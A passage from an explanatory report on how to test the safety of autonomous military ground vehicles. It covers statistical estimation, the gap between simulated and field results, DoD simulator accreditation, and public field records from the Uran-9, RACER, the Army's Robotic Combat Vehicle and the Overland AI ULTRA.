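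The saving is real, but the estimate is less certain than it looks. The 500 clean runs without a failure show only that the failure rate with a clean camera is below 3/500, or 0.6 per cent, which is 60 times the estimate. A single failure in those runs would have added about 0.2 percentage points to the estimate, making it 21 times larger. The testers measured the danger from mud precisely but learned little about other causes of failure. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) makes the general point that the method can fail when the chosen runs don't adequately cover the conditions that cause failures.

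An adversary can still help with measurement if testers first use it to find which conditions cause failures, then make those conditions more common and apply the weights. They should keep enough ordinary runs to catch what the adversary missed. As failures appear, newer methods automatically adjust which conditions to test. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) reports accurate estimates of probabilities from one in 100 down to one in 100,000, but in numerical examples much simpler than simulating a vehicle in a wood.

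The weights also depend on p, the frequency of each condition in real use. If testers assume that mud covers the camera on one mission in 1,000 and it actually does so on one in 100, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate. An army can measure how often cameras get muddy by inspecting them in the field. It can't measure in the same way how often an enemy will shift a convoy's satellite-derived position by 1.1 metres, because the enemy will do it more often once it works. For deliberate attacks, testers are probably better off leaving p out and reporting how often the vehicle fails when attacked, along with the smallest attack that makes it fail. The official who accepts the risk can then judge whether an enemy could carry out that attack.

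## When can a simulated result stand in for a field result?

A simulated result can stand in for a field result when testers have compared the two in matching conditions and found them close enough for the claim they want to make. They need this comparison because the official who accepts the risk has to know how the real vehicle will behave, even if a simulator has supplied millions of kilometres of driving. Making the comparison is realistic for some claims about grip and braking, but much harder for claims that depend on how people and enemies behave.

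The reality gap is the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and in the field. It can mislead testers in two ways, which *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls false confidence and false alarms. A simulator creates false confidence if, for example, it gives wet clay a friction coefficient of 0.5 when the true value is 0.3. In the earlier case of a soldier who drops to the ground 6 metres ahead, the simulated supply vehicle stops in about 5 metres, but the real one needs 6.7 and hits him. A simulator creates false alarms if it makes dust thicker than it really is. The simulated vehicle then misses obstacles that the real one would detect, and developers spend weeks on a fault that doesn't exist. False confidence is the more dangerous error, but after enough false alarms developers may ignore the simulator even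 when it is right.

### What an off-road simulator has to reproduce

On a paved road, a fixed friction coefficient is usually a fair approximation. Soil gives way under a wheel or track, so grip depends on how far the vehicle has already slipped. A standard formula for this, which a NATO research group uses in its vehicle models according to Jayakumar, in *Off-Road Mobility Assessment Methods and Tools for Autonomous Military Ground Systems*, is

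τ = (c + σ tan φ)(1 − e^(−j/K))

τ is the sideways stress with which the soil resists the wheel, c is how strongly the soil sticks together, σ is the pressure under the wheel and φ is the soil's internal friction angle. j is how far the wheel has dragged the soil, and K is a constant that depends on the soil. The first bracket is the most stress the soil can resist before it fails. The second describes how grip builds up as the wheel drags the soil. If K is 2.5 centimetres, dragging the soil by 1 centimetre produces a third of the available grip, and 5 centimetres produces 86 per cent. A second formula relates pressure to how deep the wheel sinks.

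These values can change within a few metres and after rain, so the simulator also needs a detailed soil map. Wheels leave ruts, so the second vehicle in a convoy drives on different ground from the first. A simulator that restores the soil after every pass can't show a follower getting stuck in its leader's tracks.

Sensors are at least as difficult to simulate. On a vehicle moving at 5 metres per second, a laser scanner that turns ten times a second travels half a metre during each turn, which distorts the scene it records. NATO's scanner model includes this distortion and the false echoes that a shiny road sign can produce. In vegetation, part of a laser pulse may hit a leaf while the rest passes through, and the leaves move in the wind. Dust comes largely from the vehicle's own wheels and from the vehicle ahead, so a simulator that treats it as uniform fog will put it in the wrong places.

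Timing errors are easy to overlook because some simulators pause the simulated world while the driving software finishes its calculations. If the real computer takes 0.2 seconds longer to respond than in the simulation, a vehicle at 5 metres per second travels another metre before it brakes.

Simulated people often walk along scripted paths, whereas real soldiers react to the vehicle. They may step behind it for cover or stop noticing it after a week. An opponent also reacts and tries to make the vehicle fail.

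Comparing a simulated sensor's signal with a real one is not enough to judge the simulation. For *Quantifying the Sim2real Gap for GPS and IMU Sensors* (2024), Mahajan, Unjhawala and colleagues drove a scaled-down vehicle 40 times in varied surroundings, then repeated the runs in simulation with five models of sensor noise. Comparing the raw satellite and motion signals did not give a useful measure of the gap between simulation and reality, so they fed both sets of signals into the same program for estimating the vehicle's velocity and compared how well it performed. This method measures the part of the sensor error that affects the vehicle's behaviour.

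### Which errors matter for which claim

A simulator can be wrong about many things and still support a narrow claim.

| Claim about the supply vehicle | What the simulator must get right | What can be crude |
|---|---|---|
| It does not get stuck or roll over | Soil strength, slope, load, tyres and suspension | The appearance of trees and people |
| It stops short of a person it has detected | Grip, slope, and the delay from image to brake | The appearance of the person |
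| It detects a soldier lying in grass | How grass, clothing and light look to its sensors | Soil strength |
| It stays on its path when jammed | Sensor drift, lost messages and timing | Leaves and shadows |
| It behaves safely in a village under attack | People and opponents, and most of the above | Very little |

TanksWorld, a deliberately simplified simulator, is good enough for comparing learning methods but not for estimating how often a real vehicle would harm a bystander.

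Researchers rarely check the whole chain from a simulator's errors to a test result. Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped 235 studies of the reality gap in automated road driving. Three quarters tried to reduce the gap, mostly by making traffic scenarios or sensor data more realistic. Only 61 reported measurements for more than one of sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. A study that measures only how real a simulated image looks can't show that the vehicle will brake at the same moment in simulation as it would outdoors.

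### Software, hardware and real vehicles in the loop

Testers can also replace part of the simulation with the real thing.

| Kind of test | What is real | Useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software in the loop | The driving software | Thousands of runs in varied conditions | May hide delays in the vehicle's own computers |
| Hardware in the loop | The software and the onboard computers | Timing faults, overload and lost messages | The sensor data are still simulated |
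| Vehicle in the loop | The whole vehicle, with virtual people or obstacles | Braking and steering without endangering anyone | The cameras cannot see the virtual people |
| Field test | Everything except the enemy | Checking all the other tests | Few runs, and few dangerous ones |

*Off-Road Autonomy Validation Using Scalable Digital Twin Simulations Within High-Performance Computing Clusters* (2024) describes large-scale, software-only testing. The researchers ran a detailed virtual copy of a light tactical vehicle on a computing cluster. The system can vary conditions such as weather, time of day, sensor position and network delay between runs. The Army's virtual test system at Aberdeen connects copies of the truck's computers to the simulation, and one test connected a whole truck on rollers.

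Testing a vehicle on rollers leaves out the soil. If testers instead drive the real vehicle across a field and add virtual soldiers, the soil, slope and brakes are real, but software has to insert each soldier into the camera image and work out which stalks of grass would hide him. Such a test is good evidence of whether the vehicle stops in time, but poor evidence of whether it would have detected a real soldier. Testers can check detection better by placing a dummy in real grass.

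Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that you can't tell from the names of these tests which parts are real. They recommend listing six parts separately: the setting, the other people and vehicles, the sensors, positioning, the vehicle's physical response, and the onboard computers. An official who sees only "hardware in the loop" may assume the test covered braking on mud when it covered only a circuit board.

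### Simulators for rough ground

The US Army's Engineer Research and Development Center built VANE, the Virtual Autonomous Navigation Environment, to calculate in detail how sensors perceive terrain and vegetation, which takes a lot of computing power. Mississippi State University's simulator, MAVS, also focuses on off-road sensing. *Analysis of LiDAR Configurations on Off-road Semantic Segmentation Performance* (2023) describes how MAVS users can set the tree species and the height and density of the vegetation. MAVS labels every laser point automatically, which avoids the mistakes people make when labeling real scans by hand. The study ran one set of tests with the same kinds of vegetation as the training data and another with different species. A person-detector for the supply vehicle needs testing with different species too, because an army can't control which plants the vehicle will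 encounter in battle.

Project Chrono, an open-source physics engine from the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Parma, is best at modeling the vehicle and the ground. It can treat soil as a surface that sinks under load, using formulas like the one above, or as a very large number of separate particles. The particle model can reproduce soil piling up in front of a wheel, but it takes far longer to compute. Testers might use the surface model for thousands of runs, then use the particle model to rerun the few in which the vehicle nearly got stuck.

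None of these simulators is guaranteed to be accurate for a particular vehicle, so researchers have built small test vehicles to check them. *ART/ATK* (2022) presents an open-source vehicle and software kit for finding out why simulated and real results differ. Cameras on the laboratory walls track the vehicle's position to within millimetres. In *A software toolkit and hardware platform for investigating and comparing robot autonomy* (2022), the same vehicle followed a path of cones that was mapped in the laboratory and then copied into the simulator. Researchers had planned off-road tests but had not yet run them.

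### NATO's mobility studies

Armies have predicted for decades where vehicles can drive. NATO's Reference Mobility Model relies largely on formulas fitted to past field tests, which makes it hard to apply to new designs. A NATO standard describes the old model as inherently limited and defines its successor as any set of tools that produces maps of probable mobility. Such a map might show a 90 per cent chance of crossing one field and a 40 per cent chance of crossing the next. The tools must combine terrain data, three-dimensional vehicle physics, soil models, models of autonomous control, and estimates of uncertainty. The final report of the NATO group that developed the successor lists the minimum soil data the successor needs, including soil type, density and moisture.

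*Predicting mobility in military operational scenarios* (Truck & Off-Highway Engineering, 2022) reports that in autumn 2018 the group compared the new methods with a real wheeled vehicle at a Michigan Technological University test site. The demonstration checked predictions about the vehicle and the ground, but a driverless vehicle can also fail because its software picks a bad route over passable ground.

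A later NATO group, with 70 members from 19 nations, took up that problem. Jayakumar, one of its chairs, describes a reconnaissance mission in which two crewed and two uncrewed vehicles leave a base, scout an area and return. The group divided the mission into 35 segments, including a soft-soil pit, tall grass, a steep slope and a deer crossing. It also assembled a shared package of driving software that can run in different simulators and is meant to transfer to real vehicles. Sharing the software is useful because if two simulators give different results while running it, at least one must be wrong.

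The group defined 220 measures, several of which compare a simulated run directly with a physical one, for example by checking whether the vehicle's position, speed and tilt change in the same way over time. When Jayakumar presented the work, the virtual demonstration was still in progress, and he said only that validation and a vehicle demonstration "may follow". The mission also assumes a working radio link, so even a simulation that matched a field run perfectly would not cover jamming.

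### Verification, validation and accreditation

US rules apply the terms verification and validation to simulators as well as to vehicles. Under *DoD Instruction 5000.61* (September 2024), which replaced a 2009 version, verification means checking that a simulator matches its developers' description and specifications. Validation means determining how accurately it represents the real world for a specific intended use. Accreditation is the official decision that the simulator is acceptable for that use, and it doesn't extend to other uses. If testers accredit a simulator for stopping distances on woodland tracks, a programme can't use that accreditation to claim that the vehicle detects people in heather.

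The instruction also limits what developers can decide themselves. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency leads on terrain, and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) makes the final decision on how a simulator represents foreign forces. A programme that wants a simulated enemy to jam its vehicles for only ten seconds at a time would need the DIA to agree that this is realistic.

Stricter rules apply when a simulated result replaces live data that an operational test needs. *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024), in force since 9 December 2024, makes the operational test agency responsible for accreditation. The agency must set the criteria at the start, including how much uncertainty it will accept. It must accredit the simulator before the runs that will supply test data, unless the Pentagon's operational test director grants a waiver. For major programmes, the director's office also reviews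 the validation plans and analyses the results independently. DoD's *Modeling and Simulation for T&E Guidebook* (2025) gives further advice.

Under the manual, testers may not validate a simulator with data that developers used to create, fit or train it. If engineers adjusted a soil model to match 50 braking runs, for example, testers need new runs on other days or other ground. The live runs must also be directly comparable with the simulated ones and cover as much of the intended range of conditions as possible.

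A lack of live data may prevent accreditation, but the manual allows testers to validate a simulator part by part, or to extrapolate from an established physical law, provided that they state the limits and quantify the uncertainty. Extrapolation is reasonable for braking on a slope slightly steeper than any on the range, because the effect of gravity is well known, but no comparable law predicts how bracken will affect a neural network's ability to detect a soldier.

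Reports must cover both random and systematic uncertainty. Adding runs reduces random error but not systematic error. If every run uses the wrong friction coefficient, the result of a million runs will be precise but wrong. The manual sets no numerical limit on how far a simulator may differ from reality, so the protection it provides depends on how strict the test agency's criteria are.

### What same-task comparisons have found off road

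Few published figures show how far simulated results differ from field results off road. A fair comparison needs the same software on the same course in the same conditions.

In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), a robot bicycle averaged 9.8 metres per second on a simulated trail but only 3.0 to 3.8 on real ones. This difference does not measure the gap between simulation and reality, because the speeds come from two different policies. Researchers trained the faster policy on a single simulated trail, and the slower one on 46 kilometres of random trails with settings that favoured staying upright over speed. The paper reports that no like-for-like comparison exists for the outdoor trail.

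*Sim-to-Real via Sim-to-Seg* (2022) tested an off-road driving policy trained only in simulation. The researchers compared its choices with recordings of people driving a Polaris vehicle in the Mojave Desert and on trails near Los Angeles. Recordings can show whether the policy would choose a path similar to the driver's, but not how its errors would build up, because the recorded vehicle never follows the policy's commands. The policy also drove the vehicle on real trails, but the researchers assessed those runs only qualitatively.

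In *A Monte Carlo Approach to Closing the Reality Gap* (2020), a wheeled robot had to visit three points within 39 seconds and finish within 2 metres of the last one. The simulated field was flat, but the real one had a steep ramp that the robot sometimes met. Better tyre physics would not have closed the gap between simulated and field results, because the simulator left out the ramp. The researchers used a short field trial to correct the simulation.

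Even on a test track, small simulation errors can change a vehicle's path. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), researchers re-ran recorded tests of a self-driving road car, with five identical simulations for each test. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator handled a slight uphill slope imprecisely. The driving software also failed to start from the real car's exact position, so the researchers had to move the simulated car slightly.

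These studies are good evidence of what causes the gap between simulated and field results, but they don't compare a full-size vehicle's failure rates in the two settings. An army that wants to rely on a simulator will have to measure that difference for its own vehicle.

### Combining field and simulated runs

Testers can use a simulator that they know to be wrong, as long as they measure its error. Suppose they pick 100 routes at random from the supply vehicle's approved conditions and drive each one in the field. They run the same 100 routes in the simulator, together with 10,000 others chosen in the same way. The combined estimate of the failure rate is

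mean of the N simulated runs + mean of (field − simulation) over the n pairs

If the vehicle fails in 8 per cent of the 10,000 simulated runs, and in the 100 paired runs it fails 11 times in the field and 9 times in the simulator, the estimated field failure rate is 8 + (11 − 9) = 10 per cent. The paired runs correct the simulator's average error, and the large number of simulated runs reduces the effect of chance in the choice of routes.

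How much this helps depends on whether the simulator fails on the same routes as the real vehicle. The variance of the estimate is

V = σ_S²/N + (σ_F² + σ_S² − 2ρσ_Fσ_S)/n

where σ_F² and σ_S² are the variances of the field and simulated results, and ρ is the correlation between them on the same route. A failure rate of 10 per cent gives a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The standard error, a measure of how far an estimate typically strays from the truth, is the square root of V. With 100 field runs and no simulator it is √(0.09/100) = 0.030, or 3 percentage points.

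A correlation of 0.9 means that if the real and simulated vehicles each fail on ten of the 100 routes, about nine of those routes are the same for both. At that correlation, the combined estimate has a standard error of about 0.014. Testers would need about 476 field runs to get the same precision without a simulator.

With a correlation of 0.3, only about four routes are the same. The standard error rises to about 0.036, so adding 10,000 simulated runs makes the estimate less precise than using the field runs alone. This happens because subtracting a weakly related number from each field result adds noise. With these figures, the simulator helps only when the correlation is above about 0.5.

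### An adjustable weight on the simulator

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, avoid this loss by multiplying every simulated result by a weight β:

mean of (field − β × simulation) over the n pairs + β × mean of the N simulated runs

At β = 1 this is the estimate above, and at β = 0 it is the plain field average. The best weight is

β = [N/(N + n)] × ρσ_F/σ_S

and the variance is then (σ_F²/n) × [1 − ρ²N/(N + n)], which is never larger than the variance of the field runs alone. The table compares the two methods for the same 100 pairs and 10,000 extra simulated runs.

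| Correlation | Standard error, weight fixed at 1 | Equivalent field runs | Standard error, best weight | Equivalent field runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.014 | 476 | 0.013 | 505 |
| 0.5 | 0.030 | 99 | 0.026 | 133 |
| 0.3 | 0.036 | 71 | 0.029 | 110 |
| 0 | 0.043 | 50 | 0.030 | 100 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the best weight is about 0.3, and the 10,000 simulations improve the result only as much as ten extra field runs would. Testers don't know the correlation and must estimate it from the pairs. With only ten failures among 100 runs, that estimate will be rough, and using the same pairs to set the weight and calculate the result adds a small bias.

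### Results with imperfect simulators

Luo and colleagues tried the method on road driving and on a four-legged robot. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) tests a related method, with the weight fixed at 1, on a robot arm that picks up objects.

| Task | Pairs | Correlation | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road car at junctions, distance to the nearest vehicle | 138 | 0.995 | As good as 807 field runs |
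| Robot arm, single-task policy | 60 | 0.72 | Over 25% fewer field runs |
| Robot arm, general policy, four starting positions | 60 | 0.59 | Over 20% fewer field runs |
| Four-legged robot, error in speed | 200 | 0.07 | Almost none |
| Robot arm, general policy, three starting positions | 60 | −0.05 | None |

The figure for the road car is impressive but probably not typical. The simulator rebuilt each scene from a recording of the real drive, so it started with nearly everything the real car had met. A simulator that has to predict mud and brambles on an unfamiliar route will do less well.

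The two rows for the general policy describe the same robot arm and simulator. When Badithela and colleagues left out the one starting position where the arm often failed, the correlation disappeared. The simulator could distinguish the hard position from the easy ones, but could not predict the occasional failure in an easy one. This is discouraging for safety testing because, as developers remove a vehicle's obvious faults, the remaining failures may be the ones that a simulator predicts worst.

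Software can sometimes learn to turn a poor simulated result into a better prediction. For the four-legged robot, Luo and colleagues trained such a correction on 50 of the 200 pairs, which raised the correlation to 0.62. They calculate that 145 pairs could then replace 200 field runs. Adding the 50 training pairs, which they leave out, brings the total to 195 and reduces the saving to five runs.

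Badithela and colleagues also warn that, with few field runs, the method with the adjustable weight can produce confidence intervals that are too narrow. In their checks, these intervals sometimes contained the true value less often than they should, and adding simulated runs could make this worse. Their own method guarantees the stated confidence for any number of runs, as long as testers choose the field conditions at random from the full set. For a claim about safety, that guarantee is probably worth a wider interval.

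Neither method helps much with very rare failures. If the supply vehicle hits a dummy lying down once in 2,000 encounters, 100 paired encounters will contain no hit about 95 per cent of the time. If the simulator also shows no hits in those encounters, the correction is zero and the estimated error looks very small. By the rule of three, however, the real vehicle could fail and the simulated one succeed in up to 3 per cent of encounters. One failure in 10,000 simulated runs would therefore not support a claim that the real vehicle fails once in 10,000. Testers learn more from a measurement that varies on every run, such as the distance left when the vehicle stops. But Luo and colleagues estimate only averages, and a vehicle with a comfortable average distance may still occasionally hit the dummy.

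*X4Val* (2026) extends the method to cases without matched pairs, such as when the field data come from an earlier version of the software. If it proves reliable for large vehicles, it could help armies that update their software every week. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) studies how to choose real trials when testers can run only 100. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) notes that methods combining a few real runs with many simulated ones do not yet cover comparing two policies, which a developer must do to tell whether an update is an improvement.

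*RoboWorld* (2026) describes a neural-network simulator that generates the next camera image after each of the robot's actions. It ranked eight robot policies in nearly the same order as real trials, and agreement improved with more trials. A correct ranking helps a developer choose between versions, but it doesn't show that the best one is safe, because a simulator that reported half the true failure rate for every policy would still rank them correctly.

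### What pairing cannot fix

The combined estimate corrects the simulator's errors only in conditions that the field runs cover. Suppose testers do all their paired runs in summer, when the supply vehicle fails on 2 per cent of routes both in the simulator and on the range. In winter the simulator still predicts 2 per cent, but on real wet clay the vehicle fails on 20 per cent. If a third of its missions are in winter, the true failure rate is 8 per cent, but the combined estimate will be 2 per cent with a small standard error. More simulated runs will reduce the standard error without correcting the estimate.

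Testers can avoid part of this problem by choosing field conditions at random from all those the approval will cover, even if that means waiting for November. If they can't wait, they can leave winter out of the approved conditions. Neither approach works for conditions that no range can provide, such as a town after a month of shelling, with rubble over the roads and people living in cellars.

When simulating enemy behaviour, it helps to separate what an attack does to the vehicle from when an opponent would use it. Testers can set up a real jammer on a range, measure how the vehicle's position drifts, and compare this with the simulator. They can also have soldiers play the enemy both on the range and in the simulator. These comparisons can validate the simulated effect of a jammer at a given power and distance, but they can't show whether a future enemy will switch it on as the convoy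 enters a minefield, or wait until the vehicles have turned back and then block the track behind them.

The Defense Intelligence Agency can compare a simulated enemy with what it knows about foreign equipment and tactics. But that knowledge describes past behaviour, and opponents will change their tactics once they have seen how the vehicles react. Paired runs can therefore support an estimate of the failure rate under a specified attack, but more simulated runs cannot show how likely that attack is.

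## What have trials and use in the field shown?

Armies have used uncrewed vehicles in many exercises and in war, but most public accounts list the tasks a vehicle completed and leave out how often a person had to intervene. In what testers call an intervention, a safety driver may brake, an observer may press the stop button, or an operator may steer a stuck vehicle out of a ditch. Without a count of interventions, readers can't easily tell how much of a success was due to the vehicle and how much to the people watching it.

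### Lost links in Syria and observers in Texas

The Uran-9 is a small, uncrewed Russian tank that operators drive by radio. Russia tested it in combat in Syria, and in April 2018 Andrei Anisimov, from a research institute of the Russian defence ministry, presented the results at a conference in St Petersburg. Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia's unmanned mini-tank* reports his finding that the vehicle could not carry out its assigned tasks.

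Operators could reliably control the Uran-9 from only 300 to 500 metres away among low buildings, although its control range was supposed to be about 2,800 metres, according to Task & Purpose. The American Foreign Policy Council lists 17 losses of control that lasted up to a minute and two that lasted up to an hour and a half. The rollers and suspension were also unreliable.

A vehicle that keeps moving at 8 km/h during a one-minute loss of control travels more than 130 metres. One that halts could stand in a street for an hour and a half. Both are dangerous in a town, so the supply vehicle needs a fallback state for a lost link. The count of 19 losses of control is incomplete as a safety statistic without the hours driven, because it would be a good record over 10,000 hours and a terrible one over 50.

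Anisimov's account is still unusually valuable because it lists failures from inside the military that owned the vehicle. In January 2019 the head of Kalashnikov, the manufacturer, announced that the Russian military had nevertheless accepted the Uran-9 and that the first production batch was nearly finished (Military Periscope, 2019). Engineers may have fixed some of the faults by then, but acceptance alone doesn't show that they did.

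The losses of control in Syria were failures of remote driving. The US Army's trials at Fort Hood in 2022 also tested some autonomy. Soldiers drove several types of robotic combat vehicle over the kinds of ground they would expect in battle, and the Army tested whether the vehicles could identify and avoid obstacles and fire on the move. Military Times reported that the tests were considered a success but that truly autonomous vehicles were still years away.

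A safety observer followed every vehicle, so the success belongs to the vehicle and the observer together. The published account doesn't include how often the observers stepped in. Rare interventions would suggest that the vehicles might soon manage without observers, while daily ones would mean that the observers were doing part of the driving.

### The robot tank the Army cancelled

The vehicles at Fort Hood were forerunners of the Robotic Combat Vehicle, which the Army planned to buy. From 2019 the Army wanted three versions, according to *Is the Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle Program Dead?*. The light version, under 10 tons, was meant to be expendable, while the heavy version, at 20 to 30 tons, was meant to survive as well as a crewed tank. By 2023 the Army had narrowed the plan to the light version, and four companies competed with prototypes.

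Much of the difficulty was in the software. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* describes industry complaints that the Army was too attached to its own driving package, the Robotic Technology Kernel, which had run into trouble in development. Even the most optimistic Army leaders cautioned that it was not yet good enough. Hickey and Vlahopoulos later steered the same package off its path in simulation by introducing small errors in satellite positioning.

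Commercial software was not ready either. After a 2024 assessment of off-road autonomy, Major General Glenn Dean, who then ran the Army's office for ground combat systems, concluded that "industry is nowhere near where people think in terms of off-road autonomy". The evaluations until then had used trails and unimproved roads, he told Defense News, in remarks that Military Times republished. On a trail, a vehicle does not have to judge whether the grass ahead is passable, one of the hardest decisions in open country. Dean gave no distances or failure rates, but his conclusion deserves some weight because his office wanted the technology to work.

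In 2025 the Army cancelled the Robotic Combat Vehicle, as two senior officials confirmed to Defense Daily. The publication's *Army Ends ITEP, FTUAS, RCV Development, HAC-D Seeks Details On Planned Cuts* describes the decision as part of a wider reorganisation that also ended development of a helicopter engine and a drone, so the cancellation is weak evidence that the vehicle was unsafe. The Army turned from buying one robot to looking for driving software that could work in many vehicles.

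In August 2025, the Army awarded contracts worth about $15.5 million to Forterra, Overland AI and Scout AI (John, 2025, *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy*). Each company had to install its software on the Infantry Squad Vehicle, a light open truck, and give prototypes to soldiers for evaluation in May 2026. It is unclear how that evaluation went. The results would be more useful than most of the evidence below because the Army planned to compare several companies' software on the same type of vehicle.

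The Army has kept buying in the meantime. It has chosen Carnegie Robotics to automate its heavy supply trucks and wants prototypes in a unit by the middle of fiscal year 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Army Picks Carnegie Robotics To Be Autonomy Provider For Heavy Logistics Trucks*. In July 2026 it picked four companies to build breaching vehicles that can work under fire, with an assessment due in early 2027. Military Times reports that a new command for autonomous systems is to prioritise autonomous combat vehicles, among others, for fielding by fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027. That leaves little time to collect safety evidence on vehicles that are still prototypes.

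### RACER's speeds, distances and missing interventions

The most detailed public record comes from RACER, a programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began in 2021. It aimed to make driverless combat vehicles keep pace off road with human-driven vehicles, according to DARPA's *RACER's Off-Road Autonomous Vehicles Teams Expand to a Second Course Location* (2022). The main test vehicle was a converted Polaris RZR, a light off-road buggy. DARPA gave every team the same vehicle, sensors and computers, so differences in performance on the same course should come mainly from the software.

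The first two experiments, at Fort Irwin and Camp Roberts in California, took place in March and September 2022. The third, in March 2023, was the first with nobody on board, and a safety operator watched from a chase vehicle. The fourth was held in military training areas in Texas. The figures below come from DARPA's *RACER's off-road autonomous vehicles teams navigate third test* (2023) and *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024).

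| | Mojave Desert, March 2023 | Texas, late 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed runs | More than 55 | More than 30 |
| Length of a run | About 6 to 18 km | About 5 to 16 km |
| Total distance | 396 km | More than 240 km |
| Top speed | About 40 km/h | Up to 48 km/h |
| Average speed | 16 km/h | Not published |
| Interventions | Not published | Not published |

The average speed in the desert, calculated from the 24.6 hours the vehicles spent on the course, is well under half the top speed. With a friction coefficient of 0.5 and a half-second delay, the earlier formula gives a stopping distance of about 4 metres from 16 km/h and 18 metres from 40 km/h. A good safety record collected mostly at the lower speed would therefore be little evidence of safety at the higher one.

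The Texas experiment was the better test of the software because the two teams had never worked in the area or seen sensor data from it, and DARPA gave them no practice before the official courses. They could adapt their software only on site, during the experiment. Testing on unfamiliar terrain follows the same principle as the Pentagon manual's reserved test data. The vehicles encountered trees, slopes, hidden ditches and creek crossings, and DARPA reports equivalent results at night.

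However, DARPA counts completed runs without saying how many the teams started. Thirty completed runs would be impressive out of 31 but not out of 60.

Shephard's *DARPA UGV programme aims to match crewed vehicle speeds* describes a planned Fort Irwin test that would evaluate both speed and human interactions. After the 2023 desert runs, the programme manager, Stuart Young, said that speeds had risen while interaction with the vehicles had fallen, and DARPA set a goal of fewer interventions for the next phase. Someone was probably counting interventions, but neither account of the 2023 experiments gives the baseline that this goal needs.

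Even if no vehicle had failed in either experiment, the combined distance of roughly 640 kilometres would support only a claim of at most one failure per 210 kilometres. That figure is also optimistic, because it combines distances that several teams drove with different and changing software.

The Texas experiment also introduced a much larger vehicle, a 12-ton tracked machine about 6 metres long. It drove more than 48 kilometres there, but only by following a set route, to test its low-level control and collect data. In October 2025, engineers at Fort Hood used it in a breaching demonstration, where it carried a rocket-launched explosive line that clears a path through a minefield. Young told Janes that the vehicle had not been able to tow a trailer before.

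DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026), an account of the programme's end, reports that the vehicles crossed complex terrain that autumn without human intervention. A U.S. Air Force video caption, *RACER Autonomy Enhances 36th Engineer Brigade Live-Fire Exercise* (2025), calls the breaching machine "semi-autonomous". Both descriptions could be right if the vehicle drove itself to the firing point and a soldier then launched the charge. To know what the software did by itself, a reader needs separate answers for driving, finding targets and firing.

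The following month, soldiers playing the enemy in a live exercise at the National Training Center, at Fort Irwin, sent the smaller RACER vehicles on long-range reconnaissance. The vehicles therefore faced thinking opponents, which no earlier RACER test seems to have provided. Young spoke of sparing human scouts from going 12 or 15 kilometres into hostile territory. DARPA quotes a sergeant who was pleased with the system, but does not report how far the vehicles drove, how often they got stuck, or whether anyone had to rescue them.

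Young considers fast adaptation one of the programme's main gains. Retraining the perception software for new surroundings used to take weeks and now takes a day. This would help a unit that lands in an unfamiliar forest, but it also means the software can change faster than testers can check it.

### Four vehicles and one approval at Fort Knox

On 15 October 2026, DARPA combined the components in a trial at Fort Knox, Kentucky. *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) reports that US European Command had asked whether autonomous vehicles could go ahead of its troops and find enemy forces. Fort Knox was the venue partly because its terrain resembles parts of Europe.

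An operator received a simulated warning based on satellite images and assigned the mission to four vehicles. The operator set a route just by marking a grid square on a passable corridor, and the vehicles used their own sensors to assess the terrain. One vehicle went ahead along a track while three waited. Halfway up a hill, it detected a possible target and stopped. Two others moved up to cover it, and a simulated rocket struck a target about 275 metres away. The fourth came forward as the first crossed the crest.

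Driving, detection and tracking were autonomous, but a person had to approve the attack. Jason Gregory, a technical adviser at DARPA, said in Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* that "they don't pull the trigger until a human says pull the trigger".

Each detection reached the operator as a cropped picture of what the robot had seen, according to OKDiario's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*, a Spanish report based on the Army's article. A tight crop helps the operator recognise a vehicle quickly, but it could cut out a person standing 10 metres away, so the size of the crop affects how well the operator's approval protects people nearby. The operator also approves only the attack, not the driving, so a soldier lying on the track would depend on the detection software, just as he would with an unarmed supply vehicle.

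About two dozen visitors watched the demonstration. OKDiario notes that nobody has published hits, misses or response times, and a single rehearsed attack would give a poor estimate of them anyway. DARPA scheduled another test for December 2026 to collect soldiers' opinions. No results from it are public yet.

### What the makers report

Companies have published more than the Army about vehicles working alongside troops. Most of this material is about the ULTRA, an off-road vehicle from Overland AI, a company that grew out of research at the University of Washington, one of the RACER teams. Paratroopers used the ULTRA to resupply mortars in Georgia in July 2025. It carries about 450 kilograms and reaches 56 km/h (*Paratroopers test autonomous vehicle with AI for mortar resupply*, Military Times, 2025). Its users can oversee it fully only while it has an internet or satellite connection, which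 an enemy would try to cut.

In early 2026, four ULTRAs spent a month with a brigade of the 82nd Airborne Division at a training centre in Louisiana. Overland AI (2026) reports that the vehicles cut resupply times by about half, and that three drove 12 kilometres to help move a command post. On an 8-kilometre run to a sniper team, soldiers used one vehicle as a decoy while another carried the supplies.

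The soldiers came up with the decoy themselves. It was a clever idea, but it complicates approving vehicles task by task, because soldiers who find a vehicle useful will quickly give it jobs that nobody has tested. The company welcomes such improvisation. It does not mention interventions, near misses or how close the vehicles came to people on foot in its statement.

During the African Lion exercise in Morocco that spring, one ULTRA with a remotely operated weapon gave covering fire while another cleared a wire obstacle alongside troops on foot, according to Overland AI (2026). This may be the most demanding setting in the public record, because an armed vehicle, an explosive charge and soldiers shared a lane. The company reports that the missions went ahead and that soldiers learned to plan them within hours, but it gives no safety figures.

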